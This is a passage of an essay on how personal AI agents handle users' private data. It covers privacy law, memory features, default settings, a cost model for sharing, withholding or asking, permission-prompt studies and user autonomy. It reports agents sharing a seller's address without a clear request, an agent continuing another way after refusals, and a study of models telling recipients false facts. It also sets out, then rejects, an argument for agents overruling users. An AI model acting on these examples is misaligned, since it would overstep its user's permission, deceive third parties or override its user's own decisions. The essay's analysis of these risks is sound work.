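|---|---|---|
| Health | Listed | Listed |
| Political opinions | Listed | Not listed |
| Immigration status | Not listed | Listed |
| Precise location taken from a phone | Not listed | Listed |
| Contents of mail, email and text messages | Only if they reveal a listed category | Listed, unless the business is the intended recipient |
| A home address typed into a template | Not listed | Not listed |
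| A bank balance | Not listed | Not listed |

Muse gave a stranger the kind of data in the second-to-last row, and Grok Bot posted the kind in the last row to a Slack channel. An agent that withheld every item on both lists would still have sent both messages.

The two laws also set different defaults for people who do nothing. In Europe, a company may not process listed data until it has an exception to rely on. In California it generally may, until the consumer tells the company to limit that use to what an average consumer would reasonably expect from the service. Loomba and Leong (2026) point out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that California's law also counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to profile a consumer, though that alone doesn't put them on the sensitive list.

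### Ordinary data that reveal a listed fact

The EU's Court of Justice has also ruled on data that aren't on the list but reveal something that is. The leading case is C-184/20, the Lithuanian case that Ohm cites. The head of a publicly funded organisation refused to file a declaration of private interests that Lithuanian law required. The country's ethics commission would have published the declaration online, including the name of his spouse or partner. In August 2022 the Court held that publishing the name would amount to processing data about sexual orientation, because a reader could work it out by comparison or deduction.

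In 2024, the Court took a similarly broad view of shopping in a case about the German pharmacy Lindenapotheke. It held that online orders for medicines are health data, even if the medicines need no prescription and the customer may be buying them for someone else. A court might be less willing to say the same of gluten-free flour, because many people who buy it don't have coeliac disease. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that when a company collects a mixed set of data and can't separate the items, the prohibition covers the whole set if even one item is sensitive.

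A user can consent to her provider's handling of her own medical letters in her inbox, but that consent doesn't cover her sister's diagnosis, which may be in the same folder.

C-184/20 also makes the legal default harder for an agent to follow. The words "my husband, Tomas" are sensitive only when one knows that the writer is a man, because they then indicate his sexual orientation. As with the grocery invoice, the agent has to infer the sensitive fact before it can protect it, so applying even a statutory list requires inference.

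### Only what the purpose needs

Article 25 of the GDPR requires companies to ensure that by default they process "only personal data which are necessary for each specific purpose", whatever topic the data concern. The duty covers how much data a company collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can see them. A company also must not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention.

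This would suit Matt Robb better than either list, because a buyer doesn't need an address until they have agreed on a price and a time. But much depends on who states the purpose. Selling a keyboard requires very little from the user's accounts, but if the provider describes the purpose as helping the user with whatever she is doing, almost anything in them might be necessary.

### The Digital Omnibus

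EU lawmakers are negotiating changes to these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that end up in AI systems. A leaked earlier draft would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait. That change would have undone the ruling in C-184/20, but the Commission left it out of the published proposal.

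The member states then proposed narrowing the exception. An April working paper from the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), would limit it to "incidental and residual" processing, in which the company hadn't set out to handle sensitive data. It would also extend Article 25 to processors, the companies that handle data on another organisation's behalf.

On 21 October the member states agreed on their negotiating position, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and allows companies to use sensitive data for AI training and biometric verification, with new safeguards. Companies could also train AI on personal data without consent if they had a "legitimate interest", though people could object, according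 to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The two sides can negotiate a final text only after that, so the current articles still apply.

Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommended adopting the package's Article 9 exception. In November, however, a coalition of civil society groups, trade unions, academics and businesses argued in an appeal, LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), that the changes would weaken fundamental rights and make the law less certain.

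The exception might not change much for a personal agent. An agent that comes across a clinic's letter while looking for a parcel number processes health data incidentally, but one that books the follow-up appointment does so on purpose, and its provider would presumably still need consent.

### What providers remember

When OpenAI introduced memory in February 2024, it said it had taken steps to steer ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive details such as health unless the user asked (Axios, *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you*, 2025). An OpenAI employee told Fortune (2024) that the feature was also meant not to save passwords and passport numbers. OpenAI still says on one help page that ChatGPT is trained to avoid remembering health details, but warns on another, *Memory in ChatGPT*, that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. These statements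 can both be true, because training can make a behaviour rarer without stopping it.

Two studies have examined what ChatGPT remembers, using data that users donated. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash and colleagues, 2026) found data in the GDPR's special categories in only 7 per cent of memory entries, but 54 per cent of participants had at least one such entry, and 35 per cent had one about health. *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* (Garimella) examined 12,112 entries from 766 users. About 65 per cent of the entries held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. But 23 contained medical records, some with drug names and doses, and two contained working credentials word for word. Another 703 identified people other than the user, such as children, former partners and colleagues.

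Language models did the labelling in both studies, and people who donate their chat histories may not be typical. Still, ChatGPT's actual behaviour clearly differed from the default OpenAI intended.

The other providers also combine settings with promises about how their assistants will behave. Google launched Personal Intelligence for Gemini in January 2026 with connections to Gmail, Photos and other apps off by default. It said Gemini would try to avoid unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, but would discuss them if asked. Anthropic introduced memory for Claude in September 2025 as an optional feature for teams, and presented it as a way to learn about people's work. According to Grantham-Philips, Meta says Muse learns about users and the people they deal with from public information and from what users choose to share, a limit on sources that doesn't rule out any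 topic.

### What agents read and send

ChatGPT's memory can draw on connected apps such as Gmail where that feature is available and enabled. OpenAI's dots go further. When the user isn't working with a dot, it uses read-only tools to look through connected apps for ways to help (Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). These tools stop a dot from changing anything in the apps, but they don't limit what it learns. Users can turn off memory sharing between dots and ChatGPT, but this doesn't automatically delete information the agent has already received.

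Providers mostly rely on user approval to control what agents do. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that OpenAI's dots ask before taking sensitive actions. Users can define what a dot may do on its own, and *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes custom rules for this and a separate check before a dot acts. Robb found that Muse asks for permission app by app and has extra checks for steps such as sending email.

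By default, providers give special protection to certain topics in memory, above all health, and to certain kinds of action, such as purchases. An address isn't one of those topics and a Marketplace reply wasn't one of those actions, so neither protection covered Robb's address. A default that depended on the recipient, such as asking before an agent tells a stranger where the user lives, would have covered it.

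Sharing can also happen where users don't expect it. With memory on, ChatGPT may improve a web search by adding remembered details, such as a location or a dietary preference when it looks for restaurants. Few people would object to that, but a dietary preference can reveal an illness or a religion, and the user hasn't typed it into the search herself.

### Written rules for the model

Companies also give their models general instructions about privacy. OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and the general principles in the October 2025 version include maximising users' autonomy where that is safe and minimising harm. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version had a rule to protect people's privacy and classed sensitive personal data as restricted content. The model was not supposed to supply such content, but it could transform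 what the user provided, for example by translating it. OpenAI illustrated the privacy rule with a public official, saying that the model could give out the official's office number but should withhold their personal number.

That rule works well when a stranger asks ChatGPT where Robb lives. It's less helpful when an agent holds his address with his permission and must decide whether to give it to a buyer, because nobody is prying and respecting the user's autonomy seems to mean completing the sale.

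Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on judgement. It asks the model to weigh individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance alongside many other values, such as access to information. It also asks Claude to handle the information and access people entrust to it as a conscientious professional would, and not to help businesses illegally violate their users' privacy. A conscientious assistant would probably have checked with Robb before giving out his address. But a user can't predict from the word "conscientious" what the model will do with her own address, and she can't easily prove afterwards that it fell short.

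### The norm nobody wrote down

If neither the user nor the provider has given an instruction, a model falls back on what it learned in training, which acts as a default that no one chose. Its training data contains many messages that mention a spouse's name in passing and very few that mention the writer's bank balance, so it tends to treat the name as ordinary and the balance as private.

Some of these habits depend on whose writing the model learned from. In Norway, anyone can look up another taxpayer's income, though the taxpayer can see who looked. In the United States, many people would be embarrassed to tell a friend what they earn. A model trained mostly on American English might treat a Norwegian user's salary as more sensitive than she would, even when it writes in perfect Norwegian.

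The absorbed norm can also change when the provider installs a new model. The user's settings stay the same, and she gets no notice that the agent now mentions her divorce a little more readily. A researcher could detect the difference by giving both models the same scenarios, but not by reading and comparing the two norms, because neither is written down.

### How firmly defaults hold

Defaults matter partly because people don't always change the ones that don't suit them. Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked people online whether they wanted to hear about more health surveys. Forty-eight per cent agreed when they had to tick a box to sign up, while 96 per cent ended up on the list when they had to tick a box to refuse. The two questions also used different wording ("notify me" and "do not notify me"), and in a further experiment the wording and the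 default each had an effect. The stakes were low, since a survey invitation is easy to delete.

Later work suggests that the effect is real but uneven. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, combined 58 comparisons and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a change that leaves people's options the same. In *(Un)informed Consent*, published the same year, Utz, Degeling and colleagues tested cookie notices on a German website with more than 80,000 visitors and estimated that only about 0.1 per cent of visitors would agree to all third-party tracking if notices left every box unticked. Few of those visitors can have studied the options and refused, since most were presumably trying to read the page.

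ChatGPT's memory provides more recent field data. Quartz reported that memory was on by default at launch, and Garimella found signs of an explicit request from the user in only 0.6 per cent of entries. ChatGPT wrote the rest without being asked. Of the roughly 1,200 people who donated their data, 766 had at least one entry, so at most about a third could have kept memory off throughout. Some of those may simply have used ChatGPT too little to generate any entries. This isn't an experiment, because nobody randomly assigned users to start with memory off. Many of the 766 may have been glad to have memory, but they can hardly have chosen the individual entries.

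People may keep a default because changing it takes effort, because they read it as a recommendation, or because switching feels like giving something up. The gift card experiment at the mall fits the last explanation, since women who started with anonymity were far more likely to keep it than others were to pay for it. With an agent, many users also won't know that the setting exists.

### The case for relying on defaults

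A good default protects people who never choose their own settings. Someone who sets up an agent in a hurry, or has trouble reading the settings, gets the same protection as an expert who spends an evening on them. Declarations can't do this, and inference does it badly for new users, who have no record to infer from.

People can also argue about a default before it applies to them. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analysed more than a thousand amendments to the Omnibus proposal's privacy rules to show how individual members of the European Parliament wanted to change those rules. Outsiders who dislike where the process is heading can read the texts and put pressure on the people who vote. The public had no comparable chance to debate Robb's two buttons before Meta offered them to him.

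Auditors also have something definite to check. If a provider says its product doesn't save passwords, a researcher can search for saved passwords. Garimella's audit took a few hours and cost less than $10 in model fees. A promise to respect each user's wishes is much harder to audit, because the auditor would have to find out what those wishes are. Providers can still make checking difficult. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details, and the sources ChatGPT displays may not include everything that shaped a response.

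Another advantage of defaults over individual choice is that they affect what people infer from silence. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) describes how people with good news disclose it, until others treat anyone who stays silent as having something to hide. Suppose 100 people apply for a flat, ten of them have a chronic illness, and the landlord asks every applicant's AI agent about health.

If the agents answer by default, perhaps eight of the ill applicants and nine of the healthy ones will switch this off. Of those 17 silent applicants, 47 per cent are ill, so silence is a strong hint of illness. If the agents withhold by default and 30 healthy applicants choose to answer, 60 healthy and 10 ill applicants stay silent, so only 14 per cent of the silent group are ill. The ill applicants are much safer in the second case because 60 healthy people left the default unchanged. Companies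 can exploit people's tendency to keep default settings, but the same tendency can protect a minority's privacy. That protection would fail if landlords began to reward disclosure and nearly every healthy applicant opted in.

### The case against

A default designed for most people will fail those who differ from them, and it will fail them all in the same way. For example, an agent might name the user's spouse by default when it arranges a work event. Most users would want that, but 10,000 of the agent's million users might be married to someone of the same sex and not have told their employers. The default would expose these same people, for whom exposure is most dangerous, whenever the agent arranged a work event for them. An agent that made random mistakes in 1 per cent of cases would also harm about 10,000 people, but they would have little in common, and most of them would be harmed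 only once.

The provider could easily miss this. A test on 100 randomly chosen users would have about a 37 per cent chance of including no one from the affected group, and average satisfaction might even go up.

The party that sets a default may set it for its own benefit. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models unless the user has opted out. By default, it doesn't train on content from business, enterprise and education workspaces. There are legitimate reasons for the difference, since companies have trade secrets and contracts to protect. But companies, which got the more protective default, also have lawyers and can take their money elsewhere. OpenAI does promise in *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in* that it never sells users' data or shares their conversations with advertisers or marketing partners.

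Public bodies have interests of their own. The Commission wanted to let people set their tracking preference once, for instance in the browser, and require websites to respect it for at least six months. Rudl reports that Germany and France were among the countries that opposed this, warning of harm to the European economy, and that the Council rejected it. Those governments were openly weighing users' convenience and privacy against advertising revenue. That's reasonable, but it means a legal default isn't necessarily what users would have chosen.

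### Defaults that make people choose

Some defaults exist mainly to make people choose. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) studied an American company that required new employees to choose whether to join its pension plan. Enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to sign up on their own. They argue that forcing a decision works best when people tend to procrastinate and want very different things. Both seem true of privacy settings.

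Ayres and Gertner (1989) proposed a related idea for contract law in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*: "penalty defaults", which at least one party dislikes enough to speak up. The law could by default bar a personal agent from sharing any home address outside the account until the user has said who may receive it. A provider whose agent can't complete a pickup would then have a strong commercial reason to ask the user a clear question, and she wouldn't have to discover the problem herself.

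But Robb did make an active choice, and the question he answered never mentioned his address. A rule that forces providers to ask would also have to cover what they ask, or users will mostly just get more buttons to click. It might also limit how often providers can ask again, since people can give in to repeated prompts. Under the Council's position on cookies, a website would have to wait four months after a user accepts or refuses before asking again, although Germany thought three months were enough.

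### Defaults for different groups

Providers already vary their defaults by type of customer. OpenAI turns its improved memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in regulated enterprise workspaces, and administrators decide whether to make it available. Parents can manage some memory controls for linked teenage accounts. Treating these groups differently is fairly easy to justify, because the provider already knows which accounts belong to each group and can explain why a hospital needs a different default.

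Porat and Strahilevitz (2014), in *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data*, argued for going much further, by using data about people to set a default that suits each person. This would help the 10,000 users in the example above, whose agents could leave out their spouses' names. But the provider would first have to work out who those users are. Under C-184/20, that would very likely count as processing data about their sexual orientation, and a leaked table of settings would identify them all.

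Grouping people by attitude avoids that problem but probably wouldn't help much, because Westin's categories and similar scales are poor predictors of what people mind. It may be better to base defaults on situations. For example, an agent could leave spouses' names out of every user's messages to employers unless the user adds them. This would be slightly less convenient for most users but wouldn't single anyone out.

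A user could also choose which group sets her defaults. A patients' organisation might publish a set for people with HIV, covering insurers, employers and dentists in more detail than she would write herself. She would benefit from other people's experience without having to foresee every case, but her provider would know which set she had picked.

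## The cost of each kind of error, and when to ask

When somebody wants a fact about the user, an agent can share it, withhold it or ask her, whether it goes by her rules, its own estimate or a default. Simple arithmetic shows which option is least bad for her.

Let p be the probability that the item is sensitive, meaning she would mind this recipient getting it. L is the cost to her of over-disclosure, W is the cost to her of over-withholding, and A is the cost of answering a question, including any delay while the other person waits.

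| Action | Cost if the item is sensitive | Cost if it isn't | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | L | 0 | pL |
| Withhold | 0 | W | (1 − p)W |
| Ask | A | A | A |

Asking is cheaper than sharing when A < pL, which means that p is above A/L. It is cheaper than withholding when A < (1 − p)W, which means that p is below 1 − A/W. So the agent should ask when

A/L < p < 1 − A/W

If A is greater than LW/(L + W), no value of p satisfies this condition, so the agent should never ask. It should share if p is below W/(L + W), the point at which pL equals (1 − p)W, and withhold if p is above it.

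*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read an incoming email and estimated the probability that its user wanted to schedule something. Below one threshold LookOut did nothing, above a second it opened the calendar and drafted an appointment, and between the two it asked the user. The thresholds depended on how good or bad each outcome would be, and users could change them. LookOut's worst mistake was opening an unwanted window, which the user could close, but a personal agent can make much worse mistakes in one direction than in the other.

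### The seller's address

Suppose a seller would find it twenty times as bad for an unwelcome stranger to get her address (L = 100) as to lose a sale (W = 5). If answering a question is a burden of 1 on the same scale, her agent should ask whenever the probability p that the stranger is unwelcome is between 1 and 80 per cent. At p = 10 per cent, the expected harm is 10 from sharing, 4.5 from withholding and 1 from asking.

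Now suppose she is asleep and the cost of asking her is 5. That is more than LW/(L + W), which is about 4.8, so the agent should never ask. It should give out the address if p is below about 4.8 per cent and otherwise withhold it. On these figures, Muse should have asked Matt Robb before sending his address at a quiet moment of the day, unless it was at least 99 per cent sure that he wouldn't mind.

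An agent can also rely on rougher guesses when asking is little trouble. If a question counts as a loss of 1, the agent doesn't need to know whether p is 5 per cent or 50, because it should ask in both cases. If it can't ask, it may have to tell 3 per cent from 6, and tests of language models don't suggest that they can judge one person's wishes that finely. ARIEL, the system that Flemings and colleagues built, escalates any request that past decisions don't settle, however little is at stake.

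The values of L and W depend on the errand, and the model leaves out some harms. For example, it assumes that withholding a sensitive fact does no harm, which can be badly wrong in medicine. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* reports that most patients surveyed had at some time withheld relevant information from a clinician, often because they were embarrassed or didn't want to be judged. An agent that left a patient's drinking off an anaesthetist's form might be doing what the patient preferred and still put her in danger.

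### If she doesn't read the question

So far we have assumed that the user answers every question correctly. Suppose instead that she approves, without reading them, a proportion m of the requests she would otherwise have refused. The expected loss from asking is then A + mpL, because some sensitive items are still shared. This is lower than the expected loss from sharing only if p is above A/((1 − m)L), and lower than the expected loss from withholding only if p is below (W − A)/(W + mL).

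With L = 100, W = 5 and A = 1, the range in which asking pays shrinks quickly:

| Sensitive items she waves through | Asking is cheapest when p is between |
|---|---|
| None | 1% and 80% |
| One in ten | 1.1% and 27% |
| Half | 2% and 7.3% |
| Two-thirds | 3% and 5.6% |
| Four-fifths or more | Never |

Most of the loss comes from the items most likely to be sensitive. For an item that is as likely to be sensitive as not, withholding has an expected loss of 2.5. Asking has an expected loss of 1 if the user reads the question, but 26 if she approves sharing half of the sensitive items without reading. With an inattentive user, the agent should withhold the items that look most sensitive, even though those seem the natural ones to ask about. How useful it is to ask depends largely on how carefully people read prompts.

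### How people treat permission prompts

In 2011, just before users installed an app, Android phones showed them a list of everything it would be able to do, and they could accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 users and watched another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17 per cent paid attention to the list during a given installation. In the laboratory group, 42 per cent didn't know the lists existed. Only 3 per cent of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Still, a fifth of the laboratory group could describe in detail a time when they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions.

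Those figures are old, but people don't seem to respond much better to prompts from AI agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove they are careless, since most of the commands are probably harmless. But in an experiment Anthropic paid for, 1,053 testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts, and 13.6 per cent of them caught it. The rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

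If the seller read questions about her address that carelessly, asking her would never be worthwhile at the values above. She may read more carefully than the testers did, because they weren't working on their own projects and a shell command is harder to judge than a sentence containing her own address. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. That check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

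The drop from 17 to 5 per cent matters for any agent that asks questions, though, because it suggests that each prompt makes people less likely to read the next one. A question about a delivery slot takes the user a few seconds to answer, and it may also make her pay less attention when the agent asks about her address.

#### Everyday errands

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant on the sort of errands a personal agent does. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. The table shows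 how often participants approved some of the unrequested actions when prompted.

| Unrequested action | Asked every time | Model filtered first | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who had written their own rules were less well protected than those who decided on everything. They chose "ask" for 81 per cent of the rules, so most decisions came back to them, and then they usually said yes. The last column exaggerates the difference because it leaves out participants who had chosen "never" and so got no prompt. Counting everybody in that group, 60 per cent of the unrequested actions went ahead, compared with 40 per cent in the group that decided on everything. Perhaps setting the rules made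 people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan added participants to the third group after the random assignment had ended.

Some of these approvals aren't mistakes. The most popular unrequested action was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which at least 84 per cent of participants approved in every group, and many travellers would welcome it. Yan measured whether the user had asked for an action, not whether she would mind it. The rate at which people approve things they mind is probably below 40 per cent, but even a rate of 10 per cent would lower the top of the seller's range from 80 to 27 per cent.

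People in the group that decided on everything spent an average of 142 seconds on their 18 decisions, or only about eight seconds each. But they had nothing else to do, and the same question is more disruptive for someone who is driving or in a meeting.

#### Turning the questions off

Many people respond to frequent prompts by getting rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with AI agents and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Some users had switched off all prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. In Anthropic's data, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

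The "Allow Always" button that Robb pressed does the same thing for one kind of request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes such options as reducing fatigue while silently widening what the agent may do. It also notes that a bare "Allow this action?" leaves users essentially guessing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, as when a seller taps three times without ever reading the prompt.

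A better question would show the message. "Send your street address to a buyer you have never met, who wants to come at 10.30 tonight?" takes longer to read than "Allow Marketplace replies?", but Robb could have answered it sensibly. It may also help to ask once about a whole errand. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them and only 3 per cent of single requests. They may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so this doesn't measure caution, but they seem to read the plans. Before posting a listing, a seller's agent could agree with her who gets her address and when.

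### Sharing a vaguer version

An agent can often share a less precise version of a fact instead of sharing or withholding all of it. The seller's agent could tell a buyer the nearest crossroads and send the street number when he sets off. Suppose this costs her 10 if the address is sensitive and 1 if it isn't, because some buyers will want to know more. If p is the probability that the address is sensitive, the expected cost is 10p + (1 − p), which is lower than the cost of either sharing or withholding the address when p is between about 1.1 and 29 per cent. At p = 5 per cent, the vaguer message costs 1.45, while asking her costs 1 if she reads the question and 3.5 if she mistakenly approves half of the sensitive items. So a vaguer message can be nearly as good as asking an attentive user, and better than asking a tired one.

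Horvitz similarly recommended that software do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure what its user wants. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. People often accept less detail in messages about themselves too, as did the participants who judged nine versions of the same news.

But a vaguer answer can also invite questions. In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write replies in 792 scenarios in which the user had something to hide. The models either wrote with no protection, left the sensitive facts out, replaced them with a broader description, or replaced them with false but plausible ones. Another model played the recipient and asked two ordinary follow-up questions. After that, a separate model tried to guess the secret, scoring 1 for the exact fact and 0.5 for the right category.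 The researchers multiplied the proportion kept secret by the usefulness of the replies to get a combined score.

| Reply | Leakage after follow-ups | Usefulness | Combined score | Rise in exact guesses from follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.694 | 6.2 points |
| Facts left out | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.730 | 8.3 points |
| Vaguer facts | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.664 | 11.8 points |
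| False facts | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.764 | 3.9 points |

Vaguer replies had the lowest combined score, worse even than replies with no protection, and follow-up questions hurt them most. Xiao and colleagues think this is because the vaguer replies sounded evasive. A model rated them 3.41 out of 5 for how natural they seemed, and rated the false replies 4.35. When the recipient pressed for more, the models writing the replies tended to give more truthful answers.

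Vaguer replies still leaked less than unprotected ones for all seven models, and they came last only because they were also less useful. The scoring also put them at a disadvantage, since a truthful reply loses half a point for deliberately revealing the category. The combined score gives privacy and usefulness about equal weight. If leakage is instead weighted at 100 and lost usefulness at 5, as for the seller's address, leaving the facts out comes first, false facts second, vaguer ones third and no protection last.

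Some people are better at being vague than these models were. In interviews for *Stigma and its impact on disclosure and mental health secrecy*, young people with symptoms of depression described telling others just enough to get support while limiting follow-up questions. They knew whom they were talking to and could judge what would satisfy that person. A buyer who hears "near the crossroads, and I'll send the number when you're on your way" has less reason to press for more than one who hears only that the seller lives in the area, because he has what he needs for now and knows when he will get the rest.

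#### Telling the recipient something false

The reply with the best combined score is a lie. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, an employee with a private reason for taking time off has her agent tell the manager that she is attending a professional training session. They argue that this is "disclosure management", because it concerns only her own affairs and the manager still knows what he needs to plan cover. They exclude cases where the recipient legitimately needs the truth, such as medical and legal ones.

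The argument is weaker than it looks. The paper compares the practice to telling a manager "I have a personal appointment" instead of mentioning therapy, but that statement is true, which is partly why people accept it. A manager who believes the training session happened may ask the user what she learned, and she would have to know what her agent had said. The test stopped after two follow-up questions and never had the user and the recipient meet in person.

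The limits are also hard to keep. In one sample reply, a woman's partner asks about a colleague disciplined for leaking information. Her agent answers that the partner has mixed up the names and that a Michael Torres left a memo in a printer tray. This answer is no longer about the user, and it could harm a real person if the firm employs a Michael Torres. Muse's "Yep, I'm here!" also sounded natural to the buyer waiting outside Robb's building.

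### Refusals that give the secret away

As with the applicants for a flat, people can sometimes guess what an agent is withholding from its refusal to answer, even when only one person's agent is refusing. Suppose that one in ten days off in an office is for a medical appointment, and that an employee's agent explains 95 per cent of her ordinary days off but only 20 per cent of her medical ones. The probability that a day off is medical and unexplained is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the probability that it is ordinary and unexplained is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. When the agent declines to explain a day off, the chance that the reason is medical is therefore 0.08/0.125, or 64 per cent. If the agent never explained any day off, that chance would stay at 10 per cent.

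To protect sensitive facts, the agent has to withhold harmless ones too, and the user loses W for each of those. If it withholds only the sensitive facts, its silence protects her less than the simple model assumes. Suppose a refusal by itself does half the harm of disclosure. With L = 100 and W = 5, an agent that can't ask should then share whenever p is below 9.1 per cent, up from 4.8 per cent in the simple model.

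Recipients may also think worse of someone who refuses to disclose something. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments in which observers trusted people less when they chose to withhold information, and rated people who admitted questionable behaviour more positively. The people who withheld information didn't foresee this. According to Discover, participants playing an employer preferred a candidate who admitted using drugs to one who left the question blank.

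Participants in the experiments thought less of people who had chosen to hide something. A refusal might therefore harm the user less if everyone knows it is the agent's default than if she had set it up herself, though the experiments predate such agents.

Even checking with the user can reveal private information. If an agent answers every question within seconds except one about its user's health, which takes an hour, the delay suggests there was something to discuss. The agent could avoid this by delaying some ordinary replies too, but that would make it slower.

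### How the errors differ

Two agents with the same error rate can leave their users in very different positions, depending on where their judgements came from:

| | Declaration | Inference | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user notice the error? | Sometimes, since she can compare a message with her rule | Rarely, because she never saw the judgement behind it | Rarely, and she may not know the default exists |
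| Can anyone undo it? | Not a disclosure, but she can change the rule at once | Not a disclosure, and the wrong guess may persist in the agent's memory | Not a disclosure, and the default stays until someone changes it |
| Does it repeat across all users? | No, but it repeats for her | Partly, among users whose agents run on the same model | Yes, wherever users have left it unchanged |
| Who can correct it? | The user | The user, if the agent learns from her, or the provider | The provider or a legislature, and the user if there is a setting |
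| Does anyone see over-withholding? | Occasionally, when an old prohibition blocks an errand | Hardly ever | Only if someone counts failed errands across many users |

Wrongly withholding a fact is usually easier to fix than wrongly disclosing it, because the agent can still send it later. An agent in doubt therefore has a reason to wait, unless waiting would lose the opportunity, as when the user is selling a keyboard and the buyer finds another one.

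Errors are harder to notice than the table may suggest. Grantham-Philips reports that Robb found out only after a stranger had come to his home, and most people who receive an address won't reveal the error by turning up at a bad time. A user who reads her agent's messages has the best chance of noticing an error with declared rules, because she knows what she asked for. Even then, she can't be sure that a correction has worked. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, watched the agent continue another way, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

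Errors in a default affect the most people, but they are also easier to discover. If Meta's prompt misleads thousands of sellers, one of them will eventually post about it, and Meta can change the prompt for all of them. Felt and colleagues hoped app reviews would work similarly, with the attentive minority warning everyone else about an app's permissions. But nobody else can spot a mistake in a rule that one woman wrote about her sister, or in what her agent has concluded from her mail.

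Over-withholding is the hardest error to see under any method. Suppose that in a month an agent over-discloses 10 times and over-withholds 100 times, and its user notices five of the over-disclosures and two of the over-withholdings. If each over-disclosure does 100 units of harm (L = 100) and each over-withholding does 5 (W = 5), the totals are 1,000 and 500. The errors she notices account for 500 and 10. Over-withholding causes a third of the harm but only 2 per cent of the harm she notices, so she will probably tell the agent to be stricter. An agent that learns from her complaints would gradually become stricter too.

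She could correct for this if the agent occasionally showed her a list of what it had withheld. For instance, the list might show that the agent refused to tell four buyers which part of the city she lives in, and that three of them then stopped replying. Reading one list a month would take less of her attention than four prompts, and she could respond with a rule for future cases. The list would need careful guarding, like any stored file of her secrets.

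## Whose judgement prevails when judgements conflict

A woman returns to work after two months of sick leave and tells her agent to explain her absence to the whole team. "Say I had a breakdown," she writes. "I'm tired of hiding it." From her past messages and its general knowledge of offices, the agent estimates an 80 per cent chance that she will regret this within a month. She would put the chance at 10 per cent. The agent has to either send the message or hold it back, and even if its estimate is better than hers, that doesn't settle which of them should decide.

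### From a better forecast to a right to decide

Someone who wants the agent to overrule her might argue like this:

1. The agent predicts better than she does which disclosures she will regret.
2. It predicts that she will regret this one.
3. So it may refuse to send the message.

The conclusion needs another premise, roughly that whoever best predicts a person's regrets may decide for her. The philosopher David Estlund calls this kind of leap the "expert/boss fallacy". His reply to anyone who knows what the law should be is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He was arguing with the economist Bryan Caplan, in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), about whether people who understand economics should have more say in politics.

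The missing premise, that whoever judges more accurately should have authority, looks implausible. Estlund points out that, on such a principle, we could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule just by deciding whether they were correct. A woman's sister may know better than she does which men she will regret dating, but that doesn't entitle the sister to cancel the dates. Authority based on accuracy would also shift whenever a more accurate judge appeared. If another company released a slightly better model next month, that model would have a stronger claim to control the woman's mail than the agent she had chosen.

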